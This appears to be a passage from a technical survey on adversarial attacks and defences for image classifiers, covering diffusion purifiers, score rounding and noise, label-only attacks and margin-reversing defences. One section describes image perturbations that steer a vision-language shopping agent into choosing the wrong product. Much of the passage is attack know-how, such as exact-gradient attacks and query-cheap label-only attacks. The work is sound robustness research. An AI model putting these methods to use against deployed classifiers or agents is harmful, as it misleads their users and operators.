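Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 5.44 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. With one widely used network, DiffPure reached 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

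These figures depend on how well the attack could compute the slope through the purifier and classifier together. The standard procedure keeps every denoising step's intermediate results in memory until it has worked backwards through them. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a 2 GB diffusion model needed up to 25 GB to track five steps, and DiffPure may take a hundred steps.

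Researchers therefore used shortcuts, such as the stand-in described earlier, which treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which proposes a purifier called SSNI, uses this attack to save time and memory. The stand-in works fairly well for blurring or JPEG compression. But Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that diffusion purifiers alter even clean images much more than simple filters do, so the slope at the output is a poor estimate of the slope at the input. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that used a neural network as the stand-in. Accuracy on 100 images was 69%, higher than without the attack, so the slopes from this stand-in were useless.

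Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the slope by solving a second equation in reverse and stores almost nothing. The resulting slope is only approximate because a numerical solver doesn't solve the equation exactly. Lee and Kim removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they could compute the slope directly. The table shows how much the choice of method mattered for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last row comes from a 2026 test described below.

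| Reported by | How the attack obtained the slope | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Stand-in that ignores the purifier | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method, with AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Fewer, larger denoising steps | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact calculation | 42.75% |

Another purifier, GDMP, steers the redrawn image towards the submitted one. Its robust accuracy was 75.59% when tested with the stand-in, but only 24.06% with Lee and Kim's method. Nguyen and colleagues explain that steering the redrawn image too close to an adversarial one makes the model rebuild the perturbation.

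The choice of attack mattered too. With the better gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack in the L∞ ball, almost 17 points more than under projected gradient descent averaged over 20 random draws per step. In the L2 ball of radius 0.5, it kept 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under projected gradient descent, so it held up much better there than in the L∞ ball.

### Exact slopes and fair scoring

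*DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to high memory use, randomness, and slopes that become tiny or huge over many steps. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) avoid the memory problem without approximating. They run the purifier forwards and save only the image and the random noise at each step. They then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time, finding its derivative and multiplying it into the result so far. Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but the calculation takes about twice as long.

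On 510 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step, this attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 42.75%. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% for a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported, and 34% for a wider network, compared with their 44.39%. The ImageNet test used only 100 images, so a 95% interval for the 22% runs from about 15% to 31%, and the drop for the wider network is less certain than the drop for ResNet-50.

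The largest drop in accuracy was for a purifier that uses an energy-based model, which gives likely images low scores. The purifier moves the input towards such images over 1,500 steps. Its developers had reported 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that approximated the purifier's gradients. Du and colleagues trained a smoother version, which kept 49.80% accuracy against the approximate attack but 6.08% when the attack used exact gradients.

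Randomness also makes a purifier's accuracy harder to measure. The purifier may redraw the same image differently each time, so the classifier can get it right on one draw and wrong on the next. In one test on 60 attacked images, Du and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy three times using a single draw per image and got 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. Using 50 draws per image narrowed the range to 55.00–58.33%.

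Scoring can also make an attack look too strong if the tester stops at the first wrong answer, because one unlucky draw then counts as a successful attack. Du and colleagues re-scored the images from *DiffAttack*'s method with 50 fresh draws each and found an accuracy of 61.57%, rather than the 46.88% originally reported. Averaging over draws suits a system that purifies each input many times, but not one open to the repeated submissions Lucas and colleagues warned about.

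Even with exact gradients, such tests still take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real*, an attack on a weaker purifier with only nine denoising steps started from 64 images and took two days on two data-centre graphics cards.

Some newer purifiers search for a clean image by following a gradient of their own, which makes them easy to test incorrectly. Suppose one purifying step changes z to z − ηg(z), where g is the purifier's gradient and η is the step size. The attacker needs the derivative of the whole step, 1 − ηg′(z), which contains a second derivative because g is already a gradient. *TARO* (2026) warns that an attack that treats g as a constant is no longer a true white-box attack. In this example, such an attack would use a derivative of 1, as if the purifier had done nothing.

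*PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a purifier with no randomness for the attacker to guess, and tests it with up to 200 attack steps. The attacker knows everything, including the random seed, but uses approximate gradients. Because testing with approximate gradients overstated DiffPure's robust accuracy by almost 40 points, *PurSAMERE*'s results are weak evidence of robustness until someone repeats the test with exact gradients.

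### Adding more noise without losing the picture

Nguyen and colleagues' defence, NADD, starts with far more noise than DiffPure does, with a standard deviation of 16 in most of their experiments, many times the full range of pixel values. To keep the picture recognisable, each denoising step also pulls it towards the submitted image, shifted by a short random distance. The shift is meant to keep the result close to the submitted image without reproducing it exactly.

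The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before the end, so the diffusion model completes the last steps without it. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pull on until the end, robust accuracy was close to zero because the model reproduced the attacker's changes, as GDMP had.

NADD was tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack and with a 200-step attack that averages over 20 draws. Both results are upper bounds, so the lower one is the better basis for comparison. The last column gives the best adversarially trained network in the same comparison, also by its lower result.

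| Ball and network | NADD, averaging attack | NADD, AutoAttack | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255, smaller | 59.52% | 71.09% | 63.38% |
| L-infinity 8/255, larger | 60.01% | 70.98% | 66.56% |
| L2 0.5, smaller | 85.30% | 81.03% | 78.80% |
| L2 0.5, larger | 85.15% | 82.15% | 82.32% |

Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that NADD beats adversarial training under AutoAttack for ℓ∞ perturbations. Judged by the lower result, however, NADD is about four to seven points behind adversarial training for ℓ∞ perturbations and roughly level with it for ℓ2 perturbations.

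On ImageNet at 4/255, Nguyen and colleagues report a record 44.23% robust accuracy for NADD, compared with 39.11% for the best of four earlier adversarially trained networks. They tested only with AutoAttack, which overestimated NADD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points, so the ImageNet figure may be much too high. They also leave attacks designed around NADD's noise and correction steps to future work. NADD's speed is a clearer improvement. It takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image, while Lee and Kim's eight-pass purifier takes 46.98 seconds.

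### One attack for many purifiers

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker can prepare for a purifier without knowing which one is in use. Using 500 ImageNet-style images at 4/255, they placed a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps in front of a ResNet-50 classifier and attacked the pair, averaging over five draws per step. They then submitted the resulting images, unchanged, to eight other purifiers in front of the same classifier.

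The table gives the share of images that each system got wrong. For comparison, it includes an attack on the classifier alone and one that used the stand-in.

| Purifier | Classifier alone | Stand-in | Through the simple purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
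| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

An attack that took 2.3 minutes per image fooled DiffPure on almost two thirds of the images without using DiffPure itself. The middle columns alone would make DiffPure look safe, because it got 4.8% of the images wrong without an attack and attacking only the classifier barely raised that figure.

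Wang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 80.4%, but this includes the classifier with no purifier. The average is 79.5% for the eight purifiers and 72.6% for the five diffusion purifiers. The attack must also be prepared against a sufficiently strong purifier. Images prepared against a mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Dziedzic and Krishnan had found the same pattern with simpler filters, where attacks worked best when prepared for a strong disturbance.

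Wang and colleagues argue that different purifiers leave similar parts of an image sensitive to small changes, so keeping the choice of purifier secret or switching between purifiers at random may help very little. Their experiment supports this for an attacker who knows the classifier, but it does not show how well the attack would work if the classifier were secret too.

### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

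Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, moved the test from single photographs to web pages. Their agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, to view a rendered shop page and choose one of five products. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product to make the agent choose it. Each colour value can change by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The changes are visible, but people could still identify the products.

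Most diffusion purifiers shrink their input to a fixed size, which makes small text unreadable. On 250 questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image to 256 by 256 pixels lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, while purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered it by 4.0. Lin and colleagues therefore used tiles for the tests below.

Varying the amount of noise produced the trade-off that Nie and colleagues had predicted. The next table gives the noise level as a fraction of the full diffusion schedule. The loss of accuracy on clean pages was measured on 200 pages, and the accuracy under attack on 60 pages with an attacker who did not know about the purifier. Brackets in this table and the next give 95% intervals.

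| Noise level | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 27.1% (17.1–37.9) |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% (38.3–65.0) |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% (80.0–95.0) |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 81.7% (71.7–91.7) |

SSNI estimates the right amount of noise from each input rather than using a fixed level. On the altered photos, its estimate barely rose, because a smooth, large-scale change looked like ordinary content. A fixed level that lowered accuracy on clean photos by the same amount kept 75.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. Divide-and-Conquer adds extra noise where the model's attention is strongest, but it did about as well without that feature.

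Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The attack computed exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers, used the stand-in for JPEG, and averaged over two noise draws per step where the defence was random.

| Defence | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) | 60 |
| Gaussian noise, 16 levels | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) | 60 |
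| Diffusion, fixed noise level 0.2 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) | 60 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) | 60 |
| The same with more background noise | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) | 60 |
| SSNI | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) | 20 |

DiffCAP, like SSNI, sets its noise level according to the input. Each of these two purifiers was tested on only 20 pages, so their drops in accuracy are uncertain. For the first four defences, accuracy was 27 to 35 points lower when the attacker knew the defence. This removed most of the protection from JPEG and plain noise, but with the two diffusion purifiers among the four, choices were still correct on more than half the pages. Extra background noise helped much more against the informed attacker than against the unaware one, but it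 lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0.

Lin and colleagues call the diffusion figures upper bounds. When they ran the attack on 20 pages for three times as many steps and added a restart, accuracy fell by another 15.0 points (2.5 to 30.0) for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points (0 to 7.5) for Divide-and-Conquer. They did not report this check for the version with more background noise, so its 80.8% could fall further under a longer attack.

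## What does a less precise output take away from an attacker?

Filters and purifiers change the image that the classifier receives. A service can instead return less precise output, by rounding the scores or giving only the label, without changing the image or the classifier. This can hinder only an attacker who lacks the model's weights and has to learn from the service's replies.

### How two scores give a slope

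A score-based attacker can estimate the gradient one input value at a time. Park, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Output Randomization*, write the estimate for input value i as

gᵢ = (L(f(x + heᵢ)) − L(f(x − heᵢ))) / 2h.

Here heᵢ is a change of size h to value i alone. L is the attacker's loss, for example the log of the correct label's score minus the log of the highest other score. The attacker submits one image with the value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, then divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two images. Doing this for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries and gives the gradient for only one step of the attack. ZOO, an early attack, therefore estimates the slope for only some values at each step, as *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) explains.

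*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that changed all the values at once in random directions and took two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. The gradient estimate doesn't have to be accurate, either. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that getting the signs of the largest 20% to 30% of slopes right is enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

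### What rounding removes

Suppose the correct label's score is 0.6211 when an attacker raises one pixel value by one level and 0.6215 when they lower it by one level. The difference of 0.0004 shows that raising the value reduces the score. If the service rounds scores to two decimals, both replies are 0.62 and the attacker cannot tell which change reduces the score.

An attacker can restore the signal by taking a larger step. If the slope is steady, moving the value by 25 levels each way produces a difference of 0.01, one full increment on the rounded scale. These probes can exceed the usual budget of eight levels because only the final image has to stay within it.

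The attacker can also change many values together. If all 3,072 values have slopes of the same size, moving each by one level in a random direction typically makes the two probes' scores differ by 0.0004 × √3,072, or about 0.022. The rounded scores differ by 0.02 or 0.03. Attacks that use random directions already do this, so rounding to two decimals should hinder them much less than attacks that test one value at a time.

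Larger steps give a less accurate estimate of the slope, because the slope may change along the way. *Prior Convictions* (2018) notes that the step size governs the quality of the estimate. When Park and colleagues tried larger steps, ZOO's success rose slightly against scores with added noise but fell sharply against an undefended network.

An attacker can also look for a point where the rounded score changes. Scores of 0.6248 and 0.6252 round to 0.62 and 0.63, so the reported difference is 25 times too large but has the right sign. A difference of 0.0004 crosses a rounding threshold only about 4% of the time, but an attacker who has two images with different rounded scores can find a threshold by repeatedly halving the interval between them. Near the threshold, even a tiny probe shows which way the score is moving.

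Rounding hides more when the model is very confident. With rounding to two decimal places, a score of 0.9999 appears as 1.00 until the unrounded score falls below 0.995. In a two-class model whose log-odds fall evenly along the attacker's path, the attacker has to go more than two fifths of the way to the decision boundary before the reported score changes.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, write that a defender can "easily" stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them, but they state this as background and give no measurement. Researchers have tested noise more than rounding, and the results for noise suggest that "easily" is too strong for rounding to two decimals. On 100 ImageNet images, Park and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced the success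 of Ilyas and colleagues' attack from 100% to 73%, and that of the attack from *Prior Convictions* from 92% to 58%. Noise ten times as strong reduced them to 2% and 7%. Rounding to two decimals typically changes a score by only about 0.003, less than a third of the weaker noise's standard deviation. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can average out noise by repeating a query, but repeating it doesn't change a rounded reply.

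Rounding the scores also can't make an attacker's search harder than returning only the label would, unless it leaves the top scores tied. Without a tie, the attacker can still see which label scored highest, ignore the numbers, and use a label-only attack.

### Why the misclassified points stay where they are

Write top(v) for the class with the largest score in a list v. A post-processor P is label-preserving if top(P(v)) = top(v) for every v. Without P, the misclassified points in the ball around a true example x with label y are

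E = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and top(f(x′)) ≠ y}.

With P in place, the label of x′ is top(P(f(x′))), which equals top(f(x′)). Every point keeps its label, so E is the same set as before. Robust accuracy is the share of examples for which E is empty, so it doesn't change either, whatever the radius or shape of the ball.

The proof doesn't depend on what P does to the other scores, so it covers defences that round scores, hide them or deliberately make them misleading. It also holds when the system has an input filter, with f(T(x′)) in place of f(x′).

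P can change only how hard it is to find a point in E. Fu and colleagues define a score-based attack with limits on both the size of the change and the number of queries, while robust accuracy limits only the size of the change. An attacker with unlimited queries could, in principle, submit every image in the ball. If each value in a CIFAR-10 image file can change by up to eight levels, it has at most 17 possible settings, which gives up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. The labels alone would reveal every error among them. Nobody could run that search, so the protection depends on how many fewer queries a real attack needs.

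### Abstaining and changing labels

The proof fails if the output stage can change the answer. The confidence cutoff described earlier can do this by making the model abstain when its confidence is low, which limits wrong answers to those the model gives with confidence. But if an abstention also counts as a failure, the set of failures grows, because it now includes low-confidence points that the model would have labelled correctly.

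Many errors can remain even when abstentions don't count as failures, because Salvatore and colleagues found that ordinary networks give confident wrong answers on inputs close to almost any image. Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2021) report in *PredCoin* that returning "Unknown" at low confidence stops targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, but not untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label.

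Noise on the scores can also change the label. If each score gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, two scores d apart swap places with probability Φ(−d/(σ√2)). With σ = 0.01, scores 0.01 apart swap about 24% of the time, while scores 0.3 apart almost never do. The noise therefore changes labels mainly near the decision boundary, where label-only attackers search. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) reports that noise hindered label-only attacks too. Those attacks use only the labels, so the noise must have hindered them by changing labels.

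Adding noise to the output scores does little to remove errors. If the noise is equally strong on every score, the original top label remains the most likely answer. A misclassified image therefore gets the correct label at most half the time, and an attacker who needs only one success can submit it again. Some images just on the correct side of the decision boundary also occasionally get a wrong label.

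PredCoin changes labels more selectively. A second, small network uses the scores to flag queries that look like probes near the boundary. The service returns the runner-up label for half of those queries, so the attacker's slope estimates average out to zero. The detector is at least 97% accurate, so the expected loss of clean accuracy is at most 1.5 percentage points. The PredCoin paper reports that the defence resisted four label-only attacks, even with 50,000 queries and when the attacker knew how it worked.

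PredCoin does more to hinder the search for adversarial examples than to remove them from the ball of allowed perturbations. For an adversarial example just past the boundary, the runner-up is often the correct label, so PredCoin may return the correct label half the time. An attacker who already has such an example, perhaps from attacking another model, can submit it twice, with at least a 75% chance of getting a wrong label at least once.

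### Searching with labels alone

A label usually changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary, so a label-only attacker has to work in a narrow region around it, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first such attack that worked on large image networks, the boundary attack. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label, such as random noise, and moves towards the original:

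1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and otherwise go back.

If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a step, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. When far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps.

On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack found errors about as close to the original images as a strong white-box attack with full access to the network did, at a typical L2 distance of about 0.13 compared with about 0.15. But it needed far more queries. On an ImageNet network, it averaged 1.2 million per image before it stopped improving, whereas the white-box attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Brendel and colleagues add that far fewer queries are enough if the attacker only needs a change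 that people can't see.

Ilyas and colleagues instead build a substitute for the missing score. They submit many randomly altered copies of an image and measure the share that get the target label. If 30 of 50 copies get that label before a small change to the image and 35 get it after, the change probably moved the image deeper into the target class. The attacker can then estimate the slope of this substitute score in the usual way, but each reading of the score takes many queries. Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of vote among altered copies to certify an answer.

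A later attack, HopSkipJump, uses the label more directly. It first finds a point on the boundary by repeated halving, then tries B small random steps u₁ to u_B from there. *PredCoin* gives its estimate of the slope as

(1/B) Σ φ(x′ + δu_b) u_b,

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and δ is the step size. Each query provides only a plus or a minus, but at the boundary that is enough to point the average in the right direction.

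Many newer attacks for the L-infinity cube don't estimate slopes. White-box attacks often end at a corner of the cube, where every value has changed by the full budget, so the RayS attack searches only for the right pattern of plus and minus signs. It flips the signs of a block of values, keeps the flip if the boundary is now closer in that direction, and repeats this with smaller blocks. Measuring the distance to the boundary takes several queries each time. *ADBA* (2024) needs fewer because it compares two candidate patterns at the same distance, and if only one produces a wrong label, it chooses that one. Within 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for RayS and under 30% for three other attacks.

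Liu and colleagues improve the starting point by choosing the first pattern from the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, which takes no queries. They then flip whole patches of matching signs together.

In a targeted attack, the hard part is often finding any direction that leads to the target class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a picture of that class and makes varied copies by rotating, cropping or recolouring it. It then uses one query per copy to test the direction that copy suggests. It refines a direction with the method from RayS only after finding one that works.

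### How many extra queries?

The table compares attacks that use different outputs, all on undefended networks. The budgets are measured in the L-infinity norm on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two attacks were limited to 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and their medians cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Output used | Task | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | ImageNet, targeted, 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
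| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | ImageNet, targeted, 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | ImageNet, targeted, 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Liu and colleagues | Top label only | ImageNet, untargeted, 0.05 | 97.5% | 36 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Top label only | CIFAR-10, targeted, 0.03 | 81.0% | 1,300 |

Only the first three rows compare outputs on the same network and task. Hiding every score except the top one multiplied the median number of queries by about four, and hiding the top score as well multiplied it by another 54. In 2018, removing all the scores therefore meant this attack needed over 200 times as many queries.

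The other rows show that this penalty was partly due to the attack. Liu and colleagues had an easier task, since any wrong label would do, but 36 queries is still very few. Yuan and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 81.0% of the time with 5,000 queries, compared with 8.0% for Sign-OPT, an older label-only method. However, Javeri and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that score-based attacks typically need fewer queries than label-only ones and succeed more often.

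Changing the model had a much larger effect on Yuan and colleagues' attack. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded only 5.7% of the time within 5,000 queries, even though it received the same kind of reply. A longer search might find more errors, so this figure doesn't measure robust accuracy. But it suggests that where the errors are now matters more than whether the service shows its scores.

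In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the image without using the target's output, so rounding that output can't slow the attack down. Brendel and colleagues cite a study in which examples made on several substitute models at once succeeded up to 100% of the time in some settings. The attacker's main obstacles are finding suitable training data and paying to train the substitutes, which Lee, Fang and Chang describe as expensive for ImageNet-scale models.

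### When the scores became too flat to follow

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, is an older example of a defence that made the output uninformative. Brendel and colleagues describe how it works. A network normally turns its raw outputs z into scores with the softmax function, here with an added constant T called the temperature:

scoreᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

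A high temperature makes the scores more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's scores at that temperature. The defender then uses the second network at a temperature of 1.

Lowering the temperature makes the scores extreme. Suppose that at T = 20 the second network gives two classes scores of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. At T = 1 the ratio becomes 9²⁰ to 1, or about 12 billion billion to 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the higher score to exactly 1, so the slope of the usual loss becomes zero, and even a white-box attacker can't use it to decide how to change the input.

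The defence reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but when Carlini and Wagner applied the same attacks to the raw outputs, before the softmax, the rate returned to almost 100%.

An attacker who can't see the raw outputs can still use the labels, because changing the temperature never changes which class has the highest score. Brendel and colleagues ran the boundary attack on distilled networks. The typical L2 distance to an error was about 1.8 on handwritten digits, compared with 1.7 for an ordinary network, and about 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.13. They call the distances fairly similar, though the CIFAR-10 distance rose by about 50%. Unlike a label-preserving post-processor, distillation trains a new network and can move the boundary a little, but the typical CIFAR-10 distance was still well inside the usual budget of 0.5.

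### The same result in privacy

Research on membership inference reached a similar conclusion. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) use the term "confidence masking" for defences, including reduced precision, that hide or distort scores but leave the labels almost unchanged. They argue that, "by construction", such defences cannot stop an attacker who uses only labels.

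Their attack measures how far a record lies from the decision boundary, because training records tend to lie further away than others. For a two-class linear model with weights w and a score p for the positive class, that distance is

log(p/(1 − p)) / ‖w‖.

Measuring the distance therefore gives the same information as reading the score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected this to hold approximately for neural networks, and used labels to find the distance with HopSkipJump.

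On CIFAR-100, their attack correctly identified whether an image was in the training set 88.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for an attack using all the scores. Guessing that every misclassified image came from outside the training set was right 83.5% of the time. Much of the leak therefore came from overfitting, which no change to the scores could hide.

They also tested MemGuard, the defence mentioned earlier that adds noise to the scores without changing the label. On shopping records, it cut the accuracy of a score-based attack from 86.1% to 50.0%, the same as guessing. A label-only attack, which tests how often random changes to a record alter its label, was right 87.4% of the time with or without MemGuard. The label-only attack used 10,000 queries per record, so here too the defence made the attacker do more work without removing the leak.

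### What higher query costs are worth

Commercial services have differed in whether they return scores. In 2018, according to Ilyas and colleagues, Google Cloud Vision gave scores for up to ten labels, while Google Photos showed labels without scores. In 2026, Javeri and colleagues wrote about classifiers that must return scores, while Liu and colleagues said that many commercial systems deliberately hide them. Liu and colleagues attacked image-recognition services from Google, Tencent, Baidu and Imagga using only labels, typically with 10 to 20 queries per image.

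The financial cost has fallen with the number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues report that one provider charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the 2.7 million queries in their label-only attack would cost about $6,500, while 36 queries would cost less than ten cents.

Extra queries may still help a service notice an attack, because the attacker has to submit many similar images. The Blacklight system compares fingerprints of incoming images with those of earlier ones, but Liu and colleagues report that it detected none of their attacks. Lee, Fang and Chang also check whether the scores follow a pattern over time, as they do when each query depends on the last reply. Their system caught every attack in tests with four common methods and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences. The service can run this check on its full scores even if users see only labels.

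## Can altered scores mislead an attacker for long?

Rounding makes scores less informative but keeps them roughly accurate. A service can instead return false scores, so that an attacker who follows them changes the image in ways that don't help the attack. Most defences of this kind keep the top label, so the model still misclassifies the same inputs. Their value depends on how much they slow the attacker's search for these inputs, especially when the attacker knows about the defence.

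### Random noise on the scores

The simplest method returns p + ε, where p is the list of scores and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. In the earlier rounding example, the attacker compared two replies whose true scores differed by 0.0004. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 in each reply, the observed difference has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The attacker would need to average 1,250 replies for each image to raise this to 84%. But changing all 3,072 values at once typically produces a difference of 0.022, which has the right sign about 94% of the time without averaging.

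*Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* derives a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of the attacker's slope estimate,

ratio ≤ 2L²β²/σ²,

where β is the size of the attacker's test step, σ the strength of the noise and L the most that the scores can change per unit of distance. The paper predicts that noise of 0.01 would raise the cost of an attack to between a million and 10¹⁵ queries. For ImageNet, however, it assumes a β of only 0.00001, and doubling β quadruples the limit. In the ImageNet tests described earlier, one attack still succeeded 73% of the time against noise of that strength. The 2021 analysis also found that quantising the scores, as rounding does, worked less well than independent noise.

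In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, averaging up to 100 replies did not help a score-based attacker. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) found that averaging did help Square Attack when the defence added noise to the logits, the raw outputs that softmax turns into scores. Square Attack adds random square patches to an image and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 56.5% of the time with one reply per image, 69.9% when it averaged ten and 88.9% when it averaged fifty.

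Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the output only when the top score is at or below a threshold θ, a rule that Zimmer and colleagues later applied to noise on the input. The noise can be stronger because it leaves more confident predictions unchanged. With θ = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the defence cut the success rates of four targeted attacks on ImageNet from at least 96.5% to at most 8%, and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point. Because the noise can change labels, it also hinders label-only attacks. But an attacker may be able to cross the boundary where two classes each score about 0.45, since the service adds no noise when the top score is above the threshold.

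### Reversing the slope

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence called AAA that misleads attackers systematically instead of at random. It changes the margin, the difference between the two highest logits, which an attacker tries to reduce to zero. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope inside each one. If l is the true margin, the middle of its interval is

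a = (⌊l/τ⌋ + ½)τ,

and the linear version of AAA aims to report

a − α(l − a).

With the default values τ = 6 and α = 1, the service reports a true margin of 8 as 10 and a true margin of 11 as 7. An attacker who tries to reduce the reported margin therefore pushes the image away from the decision boundary. The reported margin also drops suddenly from about 12 to 0 when the true margin falls below 6, which may reveal the trick. A second version replaces the jumps with a smooth wave:

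l − ατ sin(2π(l − a)/τ).

With α = 0.7, the wave reverses the slope in the middle of each interval but not near the ends.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Square Attack with 2,500 queries reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09%. With the linear version of AAA, accuracy was 80.59%, compared with 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not improve worst-case robustness, so its higher accuracy here doesn't make it more robust than adversarial training.

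Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to the defence. When the attacker tried to increase the reported margin instead of reducing it, accuracy with the linear version fell from 81.36% to 57.31% within 100 queries. Accuracy with the smooth version was 76.41% against the same attack. Chen and colleagues argued that such strategies would take real attackers a lot of effort to design, because they do not know which defence a service uses.

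Two teams later found a simple strategy, called the Pendulum attack by Dashtbani and colleagues, that works against the smooth version. The attacker starts by trying to reduce the reported margin and reverses direction whenever a set number of attempts bring no progress. This moves the image past the false peaks and valleys in the margin. In Dashtbani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries, the strategy raised Square Attack's success against the smooth version from 45.80% to 81.42%. A 100-query test could not have revealed this weakness, and AAA still made the attack much slower, as the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

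### Breaking the margin into ambiguous pieces

Fu and colleagues concluded that a smooth curve will always have stretches that an attacker can follow in one direction or the other. Their Dashed Line Defense therefore makes the reported margin jump between two branches. Let b = ⌊l/τ⌋τ be the start of the interval containing the true margin l. The two branches are

high: b + hτ + (1 − h)(l − b)

low: b + hτ − h(l − b).

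The defence cuts each interval into narrow strips and alternates between the branches from strip to strip. In the main tests, τ was 6, h was 0.3 and each strip was 0.12 wide.

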